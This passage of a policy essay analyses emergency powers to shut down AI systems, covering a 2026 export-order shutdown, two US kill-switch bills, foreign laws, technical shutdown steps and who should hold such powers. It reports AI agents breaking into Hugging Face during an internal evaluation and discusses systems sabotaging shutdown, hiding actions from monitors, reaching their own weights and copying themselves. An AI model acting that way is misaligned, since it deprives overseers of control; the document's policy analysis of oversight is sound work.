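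The Dodd-Frank Act created a procedure for the government to close large financial firms in an orderly way if they fail, and required those firms to plan for their own failure. If lending alone rarely saves a single firm, a procedure for restructuring it may be the better tool. But nobody has used this procedure on a large firm in a panic, and officials might find it too slow.

Walker's claim about 2008 can't be tested, because nobody can rerun the crisis without the AIG loan. The events of 2020 don't refute it either, because no firm like AIG was about to fail. The evidence so far supports the narrower power for crises that affect a whole market, but it doesn't settle whether that power is enough when a single very large firm is failing.

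### A checklist for drafting an emergency power

Each of these cases exposed something that the law should have settled beforehand.

| Item | What the law should settle | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must be true before anyone uses the power, and what evidence officials must record | Lehman, where officials never published the shortfall in collateral |
| Scope | Which actions the power covers, against whom, and on what conditions | AIG, where the law did not mention taking shares |
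| Consent | Who must agree, and who decides if they are absent | Bear Stearns, where one Board member could not vote |
| Compensation | Who pays whom, and how to measure the loss | The Starr case, and the profits of 1847 that the government apparently never collected |
| Review | Who examines the decision, and how soon | The letter of 1857, which Parliament debated 22 days later |
| Expiry | What ends, when it ends, and who can extend it | The facilities that closed in December 2020 |

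The Dodd-Frank rule requires broad eligibility for emergency help, which prevents favouritism. A shutdown power should probably do the reverse and normally target a single system, because turning off every large model to stop one faulty system would do needless harm. The law would then need another protection against officials who single out a company they dislike, such as a duty to state the evidence and a quick appeal.

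A rule that requires officials to consent to emergency action needs a fallback for when too few of them are available. On 14 March 2008, only four Federal Reserve Board members were available to vote on the Bear Stearns loan. An exception to the five-vote rule allowed them to go ahead, and the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* (2024) describes a similar exception that still applies when as few as two members are available. An AI incident that begins on a Saturday night could easily present the same problem.

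Compensation depends largely on the baseline used to measure the loss. Judge Wheeler compared what AIG's shareholders had after the loan with what they would have had without it. By the same method, a developer whose model was about to cause a disaster might be entitled to little for shutting it down. A company that gives up its chips to help an unrelated party has a much stronger claim because it loses ordinary income. The law should distinguish between these cases before a crisis, since an owner who expects a long lawsuit may resist an urgent order.

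Review should cover refusals as well as actions. Under Section 13(3), the Federal Reserve must report to Congress when it lends but has no similar duty when it turns a firm away. If it refused a firm as it did Lehman, the public would still have to rely on what officials chose to disclose. An agency that receives a serious warning about an AI system and decides not to intervene should have to record its reasons at the time.

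An emergency power should expire a set time after it is first used. *Guarantor of Last Resort* proposes this for a power to guarantee financial firms' debts, which would lapse two years after its first use, along with any guarantees given under it. Counting from the date of enactment is riskier because the power can expire before it is needed, as the authority for America's emergency currency nearly did just before the war of 1914.

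## The power and the means to shut down an AI system

As of early December 2026, no American law expressly lets an official order a company to turn off an AI model, but the government has forced one shutdown by using an export law. Two bills before Congress would create a dedicated shutdown authority, and the European Commission already has one. These powers differ mainly in which models they cover and how soon an official can act. All of them work only if someone can carry out the order, which gets harder as copies of a model spread.

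### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

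The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for some activity, and the requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of chips to China. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Commerce had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

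It is unclear whether the Act extends this far. A model's weights are technology that a company could export, but ordinary users never receive them because the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. No court settled the question, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Commerce let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

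The episode shows that an official can get a widely used model turned off in an evening if the developer runs it on its own servers and chooses to comply. But an export order would not work in many emergencies. For example, it would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since no foreigner needed access to them.

Two older emergency laws fit even less well. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials might use the allocation power to move chips away from a dangerous system, but Congress wrote the act to get things produced, and a plain order to stop would stretch the law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have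 an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. That might cover a foreign company renting American servers to run a dangerous model, but it hardly covers a fault in an American model during an American test.

### Laws that only require reports

State laws on frontier AI mostly give officials information. California's SB 53, the law with the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, otherwise gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Neither law gives the agency that receives the report the power to shut down the model.

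An agency that receives incident reports but can't order a shutdown could still warn likely victims and call the developer. This may be enough if the developer is willing to stop, but not if it disputes the danger. If the agency could order a shutdown but developers had no duty to report incidents, officials would have to learn about them from the news.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) combines a duty to report with a power to act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

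It covers companies that meet two tests. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions within 90 days and then annually, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

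Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down entirely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent operations to a backup, but could decide against them. Oddly, the binding rules are due after 90 days, while CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

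A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The term includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

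This definition of loss of control does not require harm. A bank's AI agent that deletes records it was told to keep might meet it. CISA could receive so many reports of minor disobedience that its staff overlook the serious ones. A limit of 15 days is also far too long for an emergency in which hours matter.

If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has a veto. The company must then preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

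The words "has occurred" rule out an order based only on a forecast. An official who learned that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen would have to wait, unless the model had already hidden something or disobeyed someone. The definition of loss of control is so broad that the official could often find such an event. This makes the power easier to use, but the stated reason for an order may not be the real one.

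A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, during which it must still obey the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, which is a serious omission because an official can use this power on thin evidence.

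The penalty is up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million for violations of the emergency provisions. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is almost 15 times what it earns from the model in a day. For one that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15 per cent of a day's revenue, so the largest developers could afford to keep running while they argued. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which might worry them more.

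The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise he will have to introduce it again. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a separate bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. But senators of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

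### Testing the bill on the July incident

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said this one occurred during an internal evaluation. One of the models was also unreleased, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others.

A company with good lawyers could contest both points, though the Secretary would have a reasonable reply on the first. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the evaluation was still running when the agents attacked. On the second point, the bill defines a covered system by the cost of developing it, and OpenAI sells other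 systems that would make it a covered company. The text leaves open whether its unreleased models would then count as well.

Even on a generous reading, the bill would have changed little in July. It would not have required OpenAI to report the warning signs of 27 June, because they came from inside the test. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and would have had until 4 August to tell the government, two weeks after it told the public.

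To fix most of this, the bill should end the exemption for testing as soon as a system reaches anything outside the test environment, and it should name internal use explicitly. Researchers still need some exemption because they deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and nobody would run such tests if each success triggered a federal order.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The much longer bill also deals with safety plans and audits, and its emergency power explicitly covers internal use. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

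| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Computing power worth more than $100 million | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Unreleased models | Unclear | Covered |
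| Length of an order | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one |
| First review | By the same Secretary, within five days | A hearing and decision within 30 days of the developer's request |
| Highest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Criminal penalty | None | Up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

The two size thresholds are close today. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. The thresholds will diverge as chips improve. If the price per operation halves, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so a model could exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold and still fall below the other bill's. Both thresholds could also miss dangerous models as better training methods let developers build them with less computing power.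 Homeland Security could respond by lowering its threshold, but officials acting under the FRONTIER Act could only raise theirs.

A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary may skip advance notice if the danger is too close to allow it. A final order requires written findings. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by slightly changing the model and renaming it. The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing. But courts may not intervene before a final order except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken provisional order could keep a model offline for 45 days.

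The July incident also fits this bill poorly. The power would cover OpenAI's internal models, but a break-in at one company probably did not threaten 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have had to argue that agents capable of such a break-in might soon do far worse. A sensible compromise would combine the lower trigger in Lieu's bill with this bill's time limits and coverage of internal use.

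Congress would need to reconcile the FRONTIER Act with the AI Kill Switch Act before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could authorise such action only if they referred to it expressly, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security might therefore lose its power under that act in the gravest cases but keep it in minor ones. The FRONTIER Act could also stop Commerce from repeating the June export order, unless the department gave a different reason.

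The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to publish risk information, undergo audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. According to a revised summary dated 19 November, the bill would let states keep stricter rules, but the sponsors had not published matching bill text by the end of that month.

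### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act is the clearest shutdown authority now in force for general-purpose models. It lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules.

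The procedure suits a regulator investigating a product better than a team responding to an emergency. Before issuing an order, the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to comment, although the Commission can waive this in urgent cases. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the unreleased model in the July incident would probably have been beyond regulators' powers in Europe too.

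Britain has no dedicated power to shut down an AI system, and its government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, as Hale reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). Ministers could fall back on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations can ban specified activities or requisition property, but Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30. Such regulations might be enough to switch off a data centre in Britain, but not one in Virginia. Ministers did not use the power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they have no practice with it.

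China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. They apply to services for the public and exempt research that a company keeps to itself. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities, with the State Council's approval, to restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security emergency. That could isolate a system whose operator will not cooperate, but it would also isolate everyone else in the region.

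Regulators in all these places wrote their rules mainly for products. The most capable systems usually exist inside a company for weeks or months before anyone outside can use them, and that is also when the company understands them least.

### Carrying out a shutdown

Shutting down a model can take up to five steps: throttling it, suspending access, stopping internal use, securing the weights and cutting off computing power. Responders would normally take them in that order, because each step is more disruptive than the last. If a system is trying to copy itself, they should secure the weights and disconnect the network first.

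Throttling means limiting how fast a model works or what it may do. The developer can do this, as can any cloud company that offers the model to its own customers. It gives responders more time without cutting off any users. In the earlier example of an intruder whose reach doubles every six hours, halving its speed would leave it with four machines after a day instead of 16. But throttling doesn't prevent harm that takes only a single answer, such as working instructions for a weapon.

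The developer can also stop outside users by suspending access, either by closing accounts or by blocking a type of request. How precisely it can target the suspension depends on what it knows about its customers, which was Anthropic's problem in June. A developer that has already identified hospitals, power companies and security teams could leave them connected while it deals with the rest. A determined attacker may open new accounts, so this step works better against careless users than hostile ones.

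Only the developer can stop internal use, and outsiders may not know it is happening. Withdrawing a model from the public leaves it available to the company's researchers and to any agents working unattended. Even the developer may miss a copy, as OpenAI did in July. The people who must repair a model may also need to run it. Rozenshtein points out that an export control on weights could bar some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem. An order should therefore let a named team keep using the model on machines with no outside connection.

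Securing the weights means preventing anyone, including the system itself, from copying or altering them. The developer's security staff and its cloud provider have to do this together. They should not delete the weights, because investigators need them as evidence and customers may need them if the fault turns out to be minor. The AI Kill Switch Act is right to require preservation, but it does not specify who should hold the copy or how well they must protect it.

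Cutting off computing power is the last resort, and the only step that does not need the developer's cooperation. A cloud company can stop the machines, and a data centre can disconnect them. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. It is harder to know which cable to unplug. The machines may also serve other customers, and a developer may spread one model over several companies and countries.

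Orders under both American bills would go mainly to the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act would also cover a cloud company that sells access to a large model and earns enough from it, but perhaps not one that only rents out machines. The FRONTIER Act would also bind anyone who knowingly acts with the developer to continue the forbidden activity. A simpler law would require the cloud provider to disconnect the model if the developer does not confirm a shutdown within, say, two hours.

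### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these steps works well once other people have the weights. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and the authorities persuade 99 per cent of them to delete it. A hundred people still have copies, and any of them can make thousands more. Vermeer thinks that containing a rogue system worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do", although he expects local measures to be enough for incidents like those seen so far.

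A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model, and one that releases a model openly gives up control deliberately. A site that hosts the files can take them down, which prevents new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that earn large sums from systems they offer as a service, so a developer that only publishes weights may fall outside it. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued for the bill by pointing to what "advanced closed-weight models" were doing (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act covers the developer of an open model, but an order would not bind someone else who runs a copy independently. In Europe, a provider could do everything it can to comply with a recall and still retrieve no files.

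Mark Nitzberg, of a research centre at Berkeley, suggests to Hall that each data-centre chip should run only while it receives a regular signal from the authorities, perhaps once a minute. This could stop even a stolen copy of an AI system, if it ran on these chips. But it would take years to replace the chips already in use, and other countries might refuse to buy chips that the US government could disable. An attacker who blocked the signal could also shut down every hospital system that relied on the chips. Vermeer has explored a more speculative option, AI agents that hunt down and disrupt a rogue system. These agents might need to break into computers whose owners had done nothing wrong.

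The most important decisions about a model's weights come before they are released or stolen. Afterwards, officials can still ask cloud companies to refuse to run the model, which would make misuse harder.

### Services that depend on the model

The June shutdown gives some idea of the harm caused by turning off a service that others use. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the two models were unavailable for 18 days. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, observes that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. According to NEPIC, a British industry group, the order also cut off users in the United Kingdom without warning. None of these sources quantifies the damage, and customers could in principle go back to older models, since the order named only the newest two.

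A continuity plan lets an official shut down an AI model on much weaker evidence, or much earlier. Suppose 200 hospitals use a model, and each hour without it does one unit of harm at each hospital. If their plan provides a tested substitute that takes two hours to start, a shutdown does 400 units of harm. If they have to spend 48 hours finding a substitute during the emergency, it does 9,600. An official who sees a one in ten chance that the model has a dangerous fault should shut it down if the fault would do more than 4,000 units of harm in the first case, or more than 96,000 in the second.

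The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This provision is too weak, because a backup has to be ready before the shutdown order arrives. A developer with customers in health care, energy or finance should have to keep a current list of them and know how long each could manage without the model. Each of those customers should have a substitute and should have used it for real work at least once.

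An earlier version of the same model is the easiest substitute, and a good one if the latest update introduced the fault. If the fault may be older, or if thieves have the weights and know the model's weaknesses, the substitute should come from a different developer. Some services might do better with paper or telephones for a day. The plan should also set the order of disconnection, with a shopping chatbot first and the model that helps run an intensive care unit last, after the unit's staff have confirmed that the substitute works.

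Customers can act before there is a law. TechTarget advises companies to cover AI intervention in their supplier contracts now. A hospital, for example, could require notice of any planned suspension and access to an earlier version. But a contract cannot create spare capacity, and a supplier under a federal order may be unable to give notice.

### The arguments over a dedicated power

In support of the bill, Moran argues that AI will and should keep advancing, and that good stewardship means keeping the ability to control it. Lieu stresses that AI agents have already hacked other companies. Two groups that campaign for AI safeguards, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, support them. Their strongest evidence may be Vermeer's remark to Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when building one is trivial, because stopping costs them money and may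 lose them their lead. A legal duty to stop would at least apply to their competitors too.

Some critics argue that the switch itself would be dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it to a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, and warns that mandatory switches would threaten critical infrastructure. This is a good argument against a signal built into every chip, but a weaker one against the bill, which leaves the controls with the company and only lets the government issue an order. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and has to protect those controls from intruders whether or not the bill passes.

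Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raise objections that are harder to answer. They find it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

The bills disagree on who decides, and each gives the final decision to one member of the president's cabinet, whose possible political motives are a separate problem. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the term "covered technology" for what can be shut off, which could mean one faulty product, the model underneath it or every product built on that model. The FRONTIER Act is more precise, because an order must name the models and describe the restrictions, and may apply to particular users or purposes.

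Evidence is the hardest of the three. In June the two sides disagreed on basic facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could settle such a dispute alone, without having to get the claim tested.

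The FRONTIER Act would require a technical assessment before a final order, but not a provisional one, and only if the Secretary has published methods for the assessment. Officials should be able to act on weak evidence at first, but 45 days under a provisional order is a long time for hospitals to go without a service over an unconfirmed report. A first order could instead last 72 hours while an independent team tests the claim, and continue only if the team reproduces the fault.

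## Who should hold the emergency powers

Both American shutdown bills would leave the final decision to one member of the president's cabinet. Congress could instead give it to an independent agency modelled on a central bank, to a body that government and industry run together, or to an international organisation. Emergency help raises the same choice, because somebody has to decide who gets scarce computing power or a response team when several victims ask at once.

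### Why central banks are independent

Governments made central banks independent mainly to control inflation. A government facing an election benefits from cheap credit now, while the inflation comes later. Workers and firms who expect this raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets inflation without an economic boom. Officials who do not need votes can promise restraint more believably. For this reason, Federal Reserve governors can serve 14-year terms, and the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997.

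The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had experienced lower inflation since the 1950s and grown about as fast as the others. This is only a correlation. Countries whose voters hate inflation may choose both an independent bank and low inflation.

Legislatures have given elected politicians more say over emergency lending than over interest rates, partly because a bad loan can cost taxpayers money. The Federal Reserve needs the Treasury secretary's approval for each programme under Section 13(3). Since 2012, the Bank of England has had to warn the Treasury when a rescue might put public money at risk, and the chancellor can then direct the Bank to lend to a particular firm.

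Independence makes officials less accountable. Voters cannot dismiss a central banker who makes a bad decision, and legislators often struggle to judge technical decisions. Congress had no vote on the AIG loan and took almost two years to change the law that allowed it.

### Tucker's principles

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions under which a democracy can legitimately delegate power to unelected officials. The goal should be clear enough for the public to monitor, and people should broadly agree on it. It should also be a goal that politicians have trouble sticking to, even when they have promised to pursue it. There should be good reason to think the officials' tools will work, and the officials should not have to make large choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

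Tucker also has rules for how to delegate. The legislature should define the agency's purpose, powers and procedures, and the agency should publish the principles it follows and enough information for outsiders to judge its work. For emergencies, he wants the law to settle in advance what happens when the agency reaches the limits of its powers in a crisis. Elected politicians should then decide whether to extend those powers.

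Emergency help in an AI crisis meets most of these conditions. Nearly everyone wants hospitals to keep working, and specialists can judge better than ministers what a hospital's network needs. But choosing between a hospital and a power company means deciding who loses, so the legislature should set the order of priority beforehand.

The power to order shutdowns is harder to assign. A government that wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival may promise to shut down dangerous models and then hesitate, which is a reason to give the power to an independent body. But taking a model away from millions of people on disputed evidence is a major value judgment, so there is also a case for leaving it to elected officials. That case gets stronger the longer the order lasts, because a three-day stop can rest mainly on technical evidence but a three-month stop is a political decision.

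An American agency might also struggle to stay independent. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued, although it treated the Federal Reserve as a special case.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest recent test of executive power over an AI company was a dispute about military contracts. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In letters dated 3 March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

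The Pentagon relied on two laws. One covers only defence contracts, while the other, a 2018 law on supply-chain security, could exclude a company from all federal contracts, according to Lawfare. The 2018 law requires the agency's head to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply first, but the agency can act at once if it finds an urgent threat to national security. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the written determination 16 days after the date on the document.

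Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The California court temporarily blocked the designation made under the defence law in March, and Judge Rita Lin struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

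The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the designation under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to reasoning quoted by MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a disagreement over its use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

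Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals court's majority also gave the best argument for executive control. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. Unlike judges, they answer to voters. A cabinet member can also act within hours and draw on intelligence that an independent agency might not see.

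But the dispute suggests that courts are a weak check on an emergency order. The two rulings took almost six and almost seven months, and the courts read the government's motives differently, although they were applying different laws and the rulings do not strictly contradict each other. The case also concerned what the government may refuse to buy, and judges might look harder at an order that turned off a product for everyone. Even so, a developer could lose its customers before it won such a case. Developers that expect officials to punish them may also report fewer faults.

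The government is also a customer for AI as well as its regulator. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) quotes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's approval. A cabinet that has imposed this requirement on its suppliers may be slow to order a shutdown itself. Whoever holds the emergency powers should not also be buying AI systems, and that separation is easier to arrange in an independent agency.

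### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a joint body of government and industry is the arrangement around the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Because the accord covers training, it should reach unreleased models, which the AI Kill Switch Act may miss. But it creates no new legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

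On 3 December, the companies and the White House task force on AI agreed on the first target dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The companies and the task force set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has 120 days to advise on broader policy and has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks.

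The accord might have helped before the break-in at Hugging Face. A team that checked OpenAI's controls could have noticed that the company had not applied its public guardrails to the internal test. But the commitments offer very little once an incident has begun. They include no duty to warn anyone outside the company, no official who can order a halt, no reserved computing power and no penalty. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, have not signed the accord, although responders might need them to disconnect a developer's machines.

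Private bodies have sometimes provided good backstops. New York's banks issued clearing house certificates in 1914 without waiting for a central bank. They had a strong reason to support one another because a run on one bank could spread to the rest. AI companies, however, may gain customers when a rival's model goes offline, so a committee of developers would have a conflict of interest over almost every shutdown. Such a committee would be more useful for sharing warnings, since the companies see most faults first.

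### Dividing the powers

A legislature can also have an agency and a minister share the decision. Suppose each would wrongly order a stop in 10 per cent of false alarms and wrongly refuse one in 20 per cent of real crises, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree to a stop, they stop a sound model in only 1 per cent of false alarms but fail to act in 36 per cent of real crises. If either can act alone, they stop a sound model in 19 per cent of false alarms but fail to act in only 4 per cent of real crises.

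For a short stop, delay is usually the greater danger, so either should be able to order it. For a long stop, the law should require both to agree. In practice they would often rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes, so these figures overstate the value of a second opinion. It would be most valuable if the agency had its own technical staff.

| Power | Holder | Limit |
|---|---|---|
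| Collecting and passing on warnings | Joint body of government and industry | No power over any company |
| Allocating computing power and response teams | Independent agency | Order of priority set by the legislature |
| Stopping a system for up to 72 hours | Agency or minister, acting alone | Written reasons at the time |
| Stopping it for longer | Agency and minister together | Fast appeal to a court, and a fixed end date |
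| Asking another country to stop a system | Minister, with the agency's evidence | The other country decides |

The last of these depends on other governments, and finance has more experience of emergency help between countries than AI does.

### How central banks lend to one another

Banks worldwide borrow in dollars, but only the Federal Reserve can create them. If a French bank runs short of dollars in a panic, the European Central Bank (ECB) can lend it only euros and whatever dollars the ECB already holds. Through a swap line, the ECB can get more. The Federal Reserve might give it $12 billion for €10 billion, and both agree that within three months the ECB will return the $12 billion with interest and get its €10 billion back, even if the exchange rate has moved. In the meantime, the ECB lends the dollars to its own banks and bears the loss if one of them fails, so the Federal Reserve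 doesn't have to judge whether the French bank is sound.

The Federal Reserve opened its first swap lines of the financial crisis in December 2007 and eventually had them with 14 central banks. Lending through the lines peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008. In 2013 the Fed made its lines with the central banks of the euro area, Japan, Britain, Canada and Switzerland permanent. It reopened the other nine in March 2020, and lending reached about $450 billion that May.

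The Federal Reserve's dollar lines left out many countries. In 2008 it opened lines for Denmark, Norway and Sweden but refused Iceland, whose banks had grown far larger than its economy. China, India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey had no line in 2008 or 2020. From April 2020, central banks that held US government bonds could borrow dollars against them, which helped some of the excluded countries but not those with few bonds. Foreign policy can matter more than finance when the US Treasury runs such a line. In October 2025 the Treasury offered $20 billion to Argentina's central bank, which had no line with the Federal Reserve.

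### What countries could lend in an AI crisis

| What they could lend | Cost to the lender | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Small | They may reveal secrets, or a flaw nobody has repaired yet |
| Specialists | Their time, for days or weeks | Security clearance, and access to private systems |
| Computing power and models | Capacity it may soon need itself | Export controls and data protection |
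| Compliance with a shutdown request | Lost income and services at home | Legal power, and trust in the evidence |

Warnings are the easiest emergency measure for governments to share. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted one treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance.

Computing power most resembles dollars, because very few countries could lend much of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel, which reported that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. A swap line for chips could work like the dollar lines, with the lender supplying a national authority that then decides which hospitals or power companies to help. But lending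 chips during a worldwide attack may leave the lender's own hospitals short, so its promise to lend would be least reliable when several countries needed help at once.

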